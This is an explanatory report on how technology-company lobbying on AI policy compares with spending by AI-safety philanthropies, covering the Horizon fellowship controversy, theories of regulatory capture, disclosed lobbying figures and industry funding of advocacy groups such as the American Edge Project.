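# Industry and safety-philanthropy spending on AI policy: how the two compare, and whether the comparison answers the charge of capture

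## What is the capture charge, and what is the spending comparison meant to answer?

Technology companies and philanthropists both spend money to influence how governments regulate artificial intelligence. The companies pay for lobbyists, trade groups, think tanks and, more recently, election committees. The philanthropists discussed here, called safety donors, give mainly to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from AI, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over very capable systems. Their grants support researchers, advocacy groups and policy staff. The largest safety donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Many safety donors have roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out which ways of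 giving do the most good.

Since 2023, critics have accused the safety donors of capturing AI policy, that is, of steering it away from the public interest and towards the donors' own priorities or the interests of leading AI companies. Defenders usually point to industry, which spends far more and, they say, has to explain itself far less. This comparison may be decisive against some forms of the charge, but the critics have not all made the same accusation.

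### Politico's report and the answers to it

In October 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy's money was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains people with technical backgrounds and places them in policy jobs for a year or two. Lazzaro (2023) described the placements in a Fortune article, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's three lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to have a government licence to work on advanced AI, and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

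The critics Bordelon quoted feared that the fellows and the think tanks Open Philanthropy funded were turning Congress towards speculative long-term dangers and away from rules that would bind companies now. *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a post on the finance blog Naked Capitalism, reprints several of the key passages. In them, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worries that a licensing regime would lock in the lead of a few large firms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, sums up the network's message to lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you."

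The most concrete policy advocacy in those passages came from Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, and did not involve Horizon. In April 2023, the month Open Philanthropy gave RAND a grant to study AI risk, Alstott circulated a detailed licensing proposal. He said that about 40 congressional staffers had received it, stressed that it was not a RAND report, and asked recipients to keep his name off the public internet.

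Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered in a 2023 interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* He said that Open Philanthropy had incubated the fellowship and paid for its first class, but that the relationship was hands-off from the start. Fellows and host offices choose each other, and the host and the fellow decide what the fellow works on. Horizon takes no policy positions and turns down money from donors who want a particular policy outcome. Open Philanthropy said that it played no role in selecting the fellows.

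Those answers deal well with the accusation that Open Philanthropy controls the fellows, since neither Lazzaro nor the later press coverage produced a case of it telling a fellow what to write. The concern about selection is harder to dismiss, because a funder who wants Congress to take a danger seriously doesn't need to instruct anyone if the people who apply already take it seriously. The evidence on selection is mixed. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, a source close to Horizon described fellows with a wide range of views, and some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. But the same article reported that two fellows' official profiles mention work on export controls for advanced chips, a policy that many effective altruists favour. It also quoted Tim Stretton of the Project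 on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who called the arrangement a conflict of interest because the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". In that wording, Stretton treats a safety donor's fellows as the industry's people, which is one of the points in dispute.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, disputed that assumption in a statement that readers discussed in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*. He wrote that rules aimed at the most advanced models would impose costs on companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and so would help start-ups that build less dangerous systems. Naked Capitalism called this nonsense, since large firms can bear compliance costs more easily than small ones. These points can both hold, depending on how legislators draft the rule. A threshold that exempts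 small developers spares them compliance costs while they stay small, but still makes it more expensive for them to grow into rivals of OpenAI.

### What capture means

The idea of capture comes from economics. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that an industry typically acquires regulation and has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. He reasoned that the state can do things for a firm that the firm can't do for itself, above all keep competitors out. The firms in an industry are few and each has a lot at stake, while the cost to the public is spread across so many people that few find it worth fighting. Requiring a licence to build advanced AI is a clear example of control over entry, which is why the licensing proposals of 2023 raised concerns about capture so quickly.

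Later scholars complained that people had begun to see capture everywhere. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss defined it as a regulated industry's deliberate steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Under their test, an accuser must state what the public interest would require, in terms that others can contest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the special interest, and give evidence that the special interest intended this shift and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it. Evidence of spending helps only with the third requirement.

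In the same volume, James Kwak described a softer mechanism, cultural capture. Writing about finance, he argued that regulators drift towards the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially, even if nobody offers them a bribe or a job. Funded fellowships fit this description better than Stigler's, because a fellow's influence comes from working in the office as a trusted colleague. But from outside, cultural capture looks much like ordinary persuasion, because an official who adopts a view will vote the same way whether the adviser was impressive or the argument was good.

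Stigler, Carpenter and Moss all wrote about industries that the state regulates. A philanthropic foundation is different because no AI law sets its prices or shields it from rivals. Anyone who accuses safety donors of capture therefore has to either broaden the concept to cover people with a cause or show that the donors are serving companies.

### Four versions of the charge

The boldest version of the charge is that safety money has taken over AI policy, or even public opinion about AI. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, made this claim in November 2025. Sacks blamed American distrust of AI on "propaganda money" and cited work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk and traced more than $1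 billion behind them to a few donors. As evidence, he pointed to polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. That gap has many possible causes, which Sacks did not try to separate. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the worries one would expect a campaign about extinction to produce. *The $43 Billion Machine*, from the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, has since attributed $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion in further commitments to a single donor class. The network it describes includes the Tides Foundation and Arabella Advisors, which serve progressive causes of every kind, so the total doesn't measure spending on AI policy.

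Others say that safety money serves the commercial interests of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models. This version of the charge is the closest to Stigler's theory of capture. Naked Capitalism claimed that because AI has few natural barriers to entry, investors are whipping up fear to confine development to the "safe hands" of incumbents. Its source for that motive was an unnamed insider, but the donors' ties to the labs are real. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, a year after OpenAI's Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major safety donor, were early investors in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president.

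Sacks has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture". According to Gizmodo, Jack Clark, the company's head of policy, replied that working with start-ups had changed its views on regulation. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more careful form of the worry from inside the movement. It asks what happens when donations from an AI company's staff become the main income of the organisations meant to watch that company. This can matter even if no one plans it, though it would then not meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, rejects the label. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

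A critic could accept Berger's denial and still object that a few rich people are shaping public policy without answering to anyone for it. This accountability version of the charge doesn't depend on the donors winning, or on their being wrong about AI. Berger told Smith that philanthropy is at its best when it backs "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical argument but no majority of voters and no paying market behind them. He was talking about giving in general, including work on shrimp welfare, and his argument seems right as a defence of unusual charity. It is a weaker defence of paying for people who help write laws, since a law binds the majority that was never persuaded. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of the foundation's team members have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. Such a policy can restrain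 self-dealing inside the foundation, but it gives outsiders no say over the foundation's aims.

The last version of the charge is that, because Congress has limited attention, every hearing about runaway superintelligence takes time from biased algorithms, misinformation or ordinary cybersecurity. VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* collected opinions on this in January 2024. Ian Bremmer, who runs the political-risk firm Eurasia Group, said that once the end of the world counts as a realistic possibility, "every other kind of risk pales into insignificance". Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the US Department of Defense, found the idea that officials are being duped condescending and wrong, and said they had been working on AI risk long before effective altruists arrived. Beall's view carries some weight because his own company takes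 no philanthropic money, but it is better evidence about the Pentagon than about a Senate office with one overworked technology aide.

### The two replies

The scale reply is that safety donors cannot have captured AI policy, because industry spends so much more on influencing it. The starkest figures for this argument come from *Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, an article in The Technoskeptic, a magazine critical of the technology business. The article responded to a later Politico piece about lobbying by safety groups. Two such groups had each spent $100,000 in a quarter, or about $800,000 a year between them. Adding roughly $150,000 from the Future of Life Institute, another safety donor, brings the total to just under $1 million. The magazine compared this with $957 million, a CNBC figure for what organisations lobbying on AI spent in 2023 on all their issues. Even assuming that only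 a fifth of that money concerned AI, it arrived at a ratio of 200 to one.

The one-fifth is a guess, but the argument could still hold if it is wrong. Capture means steering policy against resistance, and a takeover seems implausible if the other side has 200 times the money, or even 20 times. Later reporting also gives the reply some support. By 2024 Politico was reporting that a campaign led by IBM and Meta had made lawmakers less favourable to strict rules. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a forum post that excerpts the article, quotes the chair of the House AI Task Force calling licences for frontier AI "the wrong path".

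The scrutiny reply is that critics apply a double standard, singling out safety donors for conduct that is treated as normal when companies do it. The best version comes from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who posts as Mike Levine, the name of Open Philanthropy's spokesman. The commenter argued that to blame safety groups for starting the fight "presupposes that unfettered industry is the natural order of things". If the commenter is right, critics have measured the donors' influence from a starting point that industry had already shaped, and have treated only the effort to counter industry as an intrusion.

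Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* reports, citing Politico, that Microsoft and Google have also supported AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Politico, the outlet that defenders accuse of bias, therefore did cover the industry's version of the practice, and their remaining complaint is about tone and persistence. One participant in the Horizon thread conceded that the conflict-of-interest criticism of Open Philanthropy was reasonable, but offered a testable version of the scrutiny reply. The commenter had a hunch, held at 70%, that Horizon would not look unusually risky compared with the other companies and foundations that wine and dine congressional staff and advise on bills.

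### How money reaches policy

A ratio of the two sides' spending means little unless the reader knows which legal routes it covers. Registered lobbying is paid contact with federal officials and the work that supports it, which lobbyists or their employers report quarterly under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate with them. A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors get tax deductions, but it may lobby only within limits and must stay out of election campaigns. Most think tanks take this form, and a study that favours one side of a bill need not count as lobbying if it presents the facts fairly and doesn't urge readers to act. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare group, may lobby without limit and do some election work, usually without publicly naming its donors.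 It can also pass money to political committees, which hides the original donor, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises safety advocates for using such a structure.

In a funded fellowship, an outside body supports someone who works inside a government office. Lazzaro traces the legal permission to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits cover such salaries. The organization that pays the salary does not always bear the cost. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that Ben Buchanan left a Georgetown University think tank, funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy, to work on AI in the Biden administration. Georgetown went on paying him, and the federal government reimbursed it each month. Horizon pays its fellows itself. Those salaries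 are not lobbying under the disclosure law, so the 200-to-one ratio leaves out the spending that started the argument.

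## How much have technology companies spent on lobbying about AI?

Registered lobbying is the best-documented part of what industry spends on AI policy, because companies must report it to Congress every quarter. Meta, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic reported spending about $78 million on lobbying in 2025. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of that concerned AI, since they also lobbied on taxes, trade, children's safety online and other issues. Depending on how one divides the four largest companies' reports, the AI share could be as little as $19 million or, on the most generous reading, the whole sum.

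### What the companies reported

The table gives each company's federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. It starts in 2023 because three of the seven did little or no federal lobbying in 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic had no federal lobbyists that year, and Nvidia resumed lobbying only in December.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.2 | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 |
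| Amazon | 17.8 | 17.6 | 17.89 | 4.4 | 4.36 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 12.0 | 12.1 | 13.10 | 2.9 | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.36 | 2.4 | 2.69 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 0.64 | 4.95 | – | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | 2.99 | 1.02 | 1.20 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | at most 1.8 | 3.12 | 1.56 | 1.97 |

The 2023 and 2024 figures for the four largest companies come from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025), and their 2025 figures come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), a newsletter article based on Bloomberg's reporting. Most of the Nvidia and OpenAI figures up to 2025 come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by the political reform group Issue One. The 2026 figures come mainly from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

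In the table, Nvidia's figure for 2023 includes December 2022. For early 2026, Axios reported only that Nvidia's spending had held steady. Anthropic's figure for 2024 is an upper limit, calculated from the total of just over $5.1 million through the end of 2025 given in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The Examiner dates Anthropic's lobbying from 2023, while Issue One dates it from March 2024, when Anthropic registered its own lobbying operation. The 2023 money therefore probably went to outside firms.

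Between 2023 and 2025, the seven companies' combined spending rose from about $59 million to about $78 million. Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for more than half of the increase and Meta for most of the rest, while Amazon's and Microsoft's spending hardly changed. The growth therefore has a lot to do with AI, although most of the money still comes from companies that were lobbying heavily long before ChatGPT.

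Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown fastest recently. The company spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, while OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the same six months. These sums are still modest by Washington's standards. In the second quarter, the two labs together spent $3.17 million, less than the $4.18 million that the weapons maker Lockheed Martin spent.

Meta again reported the most lobbying spending for July to September 2026, at $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). That was almost the same as a year earlier. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO) found faster growth among the AI specialists. Its *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined, up 23% from the previous quarter and 61% from a year earlier.

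POGO's $7.5 million isn't comparable with the figures in the table. A 23% rise to that level implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, when the three companies' own reports add up to only $4.4 million. The likely reason is double counting. A company that employs its own lobbyists is supposed to include payments to outside lobbying firms in its total, and those firms report the same payments as income, so adding the two sets of reports counts that money twice. Double counting may also be why the Examiner has Anthropic spending $1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025, while Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) gives $840,000. POGO's growth rates are probably more reliable than its dollar total.

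Differences in how subsidiaries are counted cause a smaller discrepancy. Issue One puts Alphabet's 2025 spending at $16.62 million, against $13.1 million in the table, because Alphabet reports through several companies and Issue One adds them up. Issue One's figure for Microsoft, $10.1 million, is also higher than the table's. Either basis is defensible, but a comparison across years has to use the same one throughout.

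### How much of the money concerned AI

A lobbying report gives one sum for the quarter and a list of topics, and the law doesn't require the filer to divide the sum among them. While working at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, cainhillier tried in *Feeling the Elephant* to sort the reports by AI issue and soon ran into this problem. In one report from late 2024, Microsoft had paid the firm West Front Strategies $60,000. The topics included artificial intelligence, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance and the law that shields websites from liability for what users post. Other parts of the report covered antitrust and patents, which may or may not have involved AI. A reader can't tell whether the lobbyists spent the whole quarter on AI or mentioned it only once.

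Estimates of AI lobbying depend heavily on the method used to calculate them. According to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025), Amazon spent $4.5 million in the second quarter of 2025 and lobbied on website liability, satellite communications, AI, music licensing, taxes, fraud, trade and telehealth. If Amazon divided its spending evenly among those eight topics, about $560,000 went to AI. If the whole report counts as AI lobbying because it lists AI, the figure is $4.5 million, eight times as much.

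The choice can reverse a ranking. Anthropic spent $920,000 on lobbying in the same quarter, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and almost all of its lobbying concerns AI. Depending on the choice, Anthropic either outspent Amazon on AI by a wide margin or spent about a fifth as much.

The true figure for Amazon is probably closer to the lower one, since a company that lists seven other topics is unlikely to have spent nothing on them. But there is no good reason to assume an even split either, because Amazon sells the computing power that AI runs on and might well give the subject more than an eighth of its lobbyists' time. An even split also depends on how finely the filer divides its topics. A company that listed "AI safety", "AI and copyright" and "AI procurement" separately would have three shares of its spending counted as AI, while one that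 wrote "AI" would have only one. Congress.wiki's *Meta Platforms, Inc. and various subsidiaries* also divides Meta's reported sums evenly across issues.

Dividing the spending by the government's issue codes would work no better. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed nearly the same topics under three codes, for the computer industry, science and defence. A rule based on codes would assign a third of the $1.56 million to defence. The topics include export controls, AI in health care and the military's terms of use for AI, and only a few, such as a children's online safety bill, are not plainly about AI.

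The two assumptions give the range at the start of this section when applied to the seven companies' spending for 2025. Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft spent $66.6 million, and Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic spent $11.1 million. If an eighth of the first group's spending and all of the second group's went to AI, the total is about $19 million. If the first group's share was one-fifth, as The Technoskeptic guessed for its ratio of 200 to one, the total is about $24 million. Counting every dollar gives $78 million.

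Meta's spending is the strongest reason to distrust the top of the range. Meta spends more than any of the other companies, but not only on AI. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its lobbyists worked on online child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure, among other issues. Child safety had become urgent for Meta after juries in California and New Mexico found against it. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reported that the company was trying behind the scenes to add immunity from such claims to a Senate bill. Some of that work concerns AI, because children use chatbots, but Meta would have done much of it even if language models didn't exist.

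### What lobbying firms earned from AI

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* counted what lobbying firms earned rather than what companies spent. It found that these firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38% more than in the fourth quarter of 2024. From 2023 through 2025, they received nearly $300 million.

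Its analysts searched the reports for keywords and added up the income on every report that matched. The keywords included "machine learning" and "LLM", but also "big data", "robotics", "self-driving" and "internet of things". They counted the full amount on each matching report, as in the second assumption about Amazon, because the firms do not itemise their income by issue. They would therefore count all of the $60,000 that Microsoft paid West Front Strategies.

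That inflates the total, but the count also covers only outside firms and excludes the reports that companies file for their own lobbying. It therefore omits the salaries of in-house lobbyists at companies such as Meta and Anthropic, and in-house work is a big part of the largest companies' lobbying. Adding the $130 million to the company totals would not fix this, because it would count the payments to outside firms twice.

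The $130 million also includes money from outside the AI industry, because it counts any client whose lobbyists mentioned AI. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. Academic publishers hired a firm late in the year for similar reasons. Bloomberg Government quotes one lobbyist, Keenan Austin Reed, saying "There is no such thing as an AI client", because every client now has AI somewhere in its business. This is a problem for the scale reply, since some of the largest sums counted as industry spending came from groups trying to restrain AI developers.

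Issue One found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress. Alphabet had 111 and Meta 86. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reported 307 for the six companies in the previous quarter. About 30 people in each count worked for outside firms with two or more of the six as clients. The totals include everyone registered to lobby for these companies, whether they worked on AI or on other issues such as tax. They still give a sense of reach, because a company with that many lobbyists can follow dozens of bills at once and still have someone available to call a Senate office.

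### Lobbying outside the company totals

Trade associations lobby on their members' behalf and file separately. In the second quarter of 2026, TechNet spent $440,000 and NetChoice, whose members include Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, spent $60,000. The Data Center Coalition spent a record $420,000 in the first quarter, up from $123,000 a year earlier, as data centres became a political issue. These sums would not change the overall picture much. NetChoice's lobbying budget is also a poor measure of its influence, because it sues states to block laws it dislikes, and lawsuits can affect policy but are not lobbying. *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration* (Minkin, 2025) gives the example of California's rules on designing websites for children.

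State lobbying is harder to add up because each state keeps its own records. In Minnesota, Meta reported $75,740 for 2025, slightly less than for 2022, according to *Meta Platforms, Inc*, a page on Concourse, which collects state disclosures. If Meta spent that much in all 50 states, the total would be about $3.8 million, or a seventh of what it spent on federal lobbying. The real figure may well be higher, since California and New York matter far more to a technology company than the average state. But on this evidence, state lobbying adds to the federal figure and does not far exceed it.

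Campaigns aimed at the public can cost much more, and they do not appear in federal lobbying reports. A California filing signed by a company officer in January 2026 lists OpenAI as a sponsor of a committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition (OpenAI, 2026). Companies also pay for advice that is not registered as lobbying. TurbineOne, a defence AI company, uses the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners to shape its message on AI, but the firm is not registered to lobby for it, so the fees stay private. Some access costs almost nothing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump several times in 2025, and lobbying totals cannot measure the value of those meetings.

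American companies have the largest lobbying presence in Brussels too. Kitson (2026), in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*, summarises a Financial Times analysis which found that Google, Apple and Amazon each held more meetings with European Parliament and European Commission officials than any single European company did, and that American firms also spent more on political influence. As in Washington, the ranking covers lobbying on all subjects, not just AI. It compares individual companies, so it can't establish that American technology firms outspend European industry as a whole.

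### What the companies asked for

Technology companies have wanted different and sometimes opposite things on AI, but the scale reply treats them as one side. That may be close enough for taxes or website liability.

Their sharpest disagreement has been over preemption, meaning federal action that overrides state AI laws. In 2025 OpenAI and Google supported a budget bill provision that would have effectively barred states from regulating AI. They argued that differing state laws would create legal uncertainty and slow innovation. Anthropic opposed the provision, saying the country could not wait for Congress to act. The Senate passed the bill without the provision in July, and in December Trump issued an executive order to limit state AI laws.

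The two labs also backed rival bills in Illinois, according to *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026). OpenAI supported a bill that would exempt developers of frontier models from liability for causing death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic supported one that would make developers publish a safety and child-protection plan and set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. But OpenAI supported some federal oversight in 2026. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, notes that the company worked with the White House on an executive order Trump signed in June. The order lets developers give the government their models for cybersecurity tests for up to 30 days before release, but does not require them to.

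These differences complicate any comparison between industry's spending and that of the safety donors. In POGO's article, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, says that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO adds that some companies favour more oversight. Anthropic's $3.12 million was only 4% of what the seven companies spent in 2025, so moving it to the safety donors' side would barely change a ratio based on all seven. It would greatly change a ratio based on the two specialist labs alone, because Anthropic accounted for about half of their combined lobbying spending in 2025 and 61% in the first half of 2026.

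But moving all of Anthropic's money would go too far, because much of its recent lobbying has been about its own business. In early 2026 it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over what the military could use its models for, and its report lists procurement, supply-chain risk and acceptable use among its topics. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, which took its models offline and forced it into urgent negotiations. Anthropic would lobby on that problem whatever it thought about state laws.

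Lobbying reports on computer chips list the subjects a company lobbied on but not the positions it took. Nvidia reported work on reforming export controls. Anthropic reported work on the same controls and on the GAIN AI Act, which would make American chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before foreign ones. Nvidia's interest is clear enough, because export limits had cost it an estimated $50 billion in sales to China. The company increased its lobbying nearly eightfold in 2025, and by the end of the year the administration had allowed it to sell advanced chips there. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reports that Congress also dropped limits on such sales from its annual defence bill, though critics in both parties were still pressing for the limits. This sequence of events doesn't establish whether the lobbying caused either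 decision.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that in October 2026 AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down AI development together. Competitors normally can't agree to hold back their products, because such agreements tend to protect them at their customers' expense. An official who believes that the race between labs is dangerous would see the exemption as a way to stop the race, but the Trump administration saw an attempt by the leaders to keep out challengers. The request alone doesn't settle the charge that safety arguments serve the leading labs, because companies would need the same exemption for a sincere safety campaign as for a cartel. The terms of the exemption would be better evidence, especially whether the government supervised the slowdown and whether smaller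 developers had to join it.

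## How does industry money reach think tanks, advocacy groups and universities?

Technology companies also pay other organisations to work on policy, and most of that money never appears in a lobbying report. Some of it goes to think tanks and universities as ordinary donations, and some to advocacy groups that exist to argue the industry's case. No complete total exists, but two advocacy groups with usable records, the American Edge Project and Build American AI, account for between $10 million and $200 million since late 2021, depending on how much of their work counts as AI policy.

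### How a gift becomes an independent voice

An official who hears from Google that a rule would hurt small businesses has reason to be sceptical, but may take the same point more seriously from an association of small businesses. Companies can exploit this difference. Their Washington staff follow agencies and Congress daily and can often see a decision coming. The company then looks for a group that already leans its way and gives it money for research, an event or general running costs. Nobody has to tell the group what to write, but the money gives it more staff time for the issue. When it speaks up, officials hear what sounds like a second, independent opinion.

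This funding works best if officials don't know about it. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 2010 email from an executive at Monsanto, which was funding groups to argue against a ban on its weedkiller Roundup. The executive wrote that the key would be "keeping Monsanto in the background".

The group doesn't need expertise in the subject. In an article for ProMarket, the same economists describe a homeless shelter that supported AT&T's proposed merger with T-Mobile immediately after receiving a grant from AT&T's foundation. An unlikely ally may be more useful than an obvious one. *Hall of Mirrors* cites research on bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014, which found that committees were more likely to consider a bill if its supporters came from different kinds of interest group. Neither the number of supporters nor their campaign contributions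 showed such an association.

### What economists have measured

Emails like Monsanto's rarely become public, so most of the systematic evidence comes from patterns in corporate giving. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) examined giving by 324 charitable foundations of large American companies between 1998 and 2014. For each company and member of the House of Representatives, the paper counted the issues the company lobbied on that the member's committees handled. When that number rose, for instance because the member had joined a new committee, the company's foundation gave more to charities in the member's district. The paper compared each foundation's gifts to a district with its gifts to the same district at other times, so a company's habit of giving near its headquarters can't explain the result.

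They then estimated how much corporate charity was political by comparing it with contributions from companies' political action committees to candidates, which they assumed were entirely political. A 1% rise in the number of shared issues went with a rise of about 0.637% in campaign contributions and 0.040% in charitable gifts. Dividing 0.040 by 0.637 gives a political share of 6.3%. If that share held for all of the roughly $18 billion that American companies gave to charity in 2014, about $1.13 billion was political, equal to 35% of federal lobbying spending that year.

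The 6.3% estimate depends on the strong assumption that a seat on the right committee raises the value of campaign money and charitable money to the company by the same proportion. If the seat raises the value of campaign money by twice as much as that of charitable money, the estimate doubles to 12.6%. Bertrand and colleagues also didn't measure what the companies got in return.

It would be a mistake to apply the 35% to the $78 million that seven AI companies spent on lobbying in 2025 and add $27 million to industry's side. The estimate covers large companies of every kind, in years before most of them had any interest in AI law, and it comes mainly from gifts to local charities. A gift to a food bank in a committee member's district may win the member's goodwill, but it doesn't fund policy research such as a study of AI licensing.

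*Hall of Mirrors* is closer to the work of think tanks, because it deals with what grantees told the government. Federal agencies must normally invite and consider public comments before finalising a rule. Bertrand and colleagues collected the comments that organisations submitted between 2003 and 2016 and matched them with grants from corporate foundations. Their sample had 892 companies and 11,002 non-profits.

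In the year after a gift, a non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that the donor had also commented on. Its comments resembled the donor's more than other non-profits' comments did, and more than its own did when it had not just received a gift. If a company's recent grantee had also commented on a rule, the agency's explanation of the final rule was more similar to the company's comment. For the most important rules, agencies received three comments from non-profits with financial ties to a commenting company for every five comments from companies.

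This may mean that non-profits sell their opinions, or that companies give money to non-profits that already agree with them when that agreement is useful. Bertrand and colleagues can't rule out the second explanation, though it requires companies to time their gifts very precisely. Even if it is right, an agency that doesn't know about the money will overestimate how much independent support the company has. The worry about how Open Philanthropy's fellows are selected is similar.

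Similar wording is weaker evidence than a changed rule, because an agency may discuss a company's argument at length and then reject it. The data also leave out most corporate giving. Companies gave $17.8 billion to charity in 2014, but only about $5.5 billion went through their foundations. They don't have to disclose who received the rest, and a company that wanted to conceal a gift would presumably prefer to give that way.

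### American Edge

Meta's support for the American Edge Project, which began in December 2019, is a well-documented case from the technology industry. As a 501(c)(4) group, American Edge doesn't have to name its donors. But a Facebook spokesperson told The Washington Post in May 2020 that the company was contributing, and the group's first tax return listed a single donation of $4 million. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* infers from this that Facebook was the only funder. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* uses tax records and CNBC reporting to trace $38 million to the company over the group's first two fiscal years. The source of the group's money since then is not public.

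The table shows the group's finances in millions of dollars since that period, from tax filings reproduced in Grantable's *American Edge*.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Spending | Grants to other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 47.5 | 46.8 | 0.11 |
| 2023 | 31.9 | 30.4 | 0.31 |
| 2024 | 24.1 | 34.0 | 0.25 |
| 2025 | 26.1 | 28.2 | 0.16 |

American Edge first became known for opposing antitrust enforcement. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Investigation* (2022) describes a campaign that relied on the concerns of small businesses and fear of China. The group had two dozen member organisations, and it recruited a former Republican congressman, Greg Walden, and a former Democratic senator, Heidi Heitkamp, to lead its advisory board. It gave grants, often of about $10,000, to bodies such as the Hispanic Heritage Foundation, the Arizona Chamber of Commerce and the National Puerto Rican Chamber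 of Commerce. Its grants over the four years totalled less than 1% of its spending. The grants were for general support, and the tax filings can't show whether any recipient changed its position. But the grants fit the pattern in *Hall of Mirrors*, and they suggest that a group can assemble a varied list of allies for very little money.

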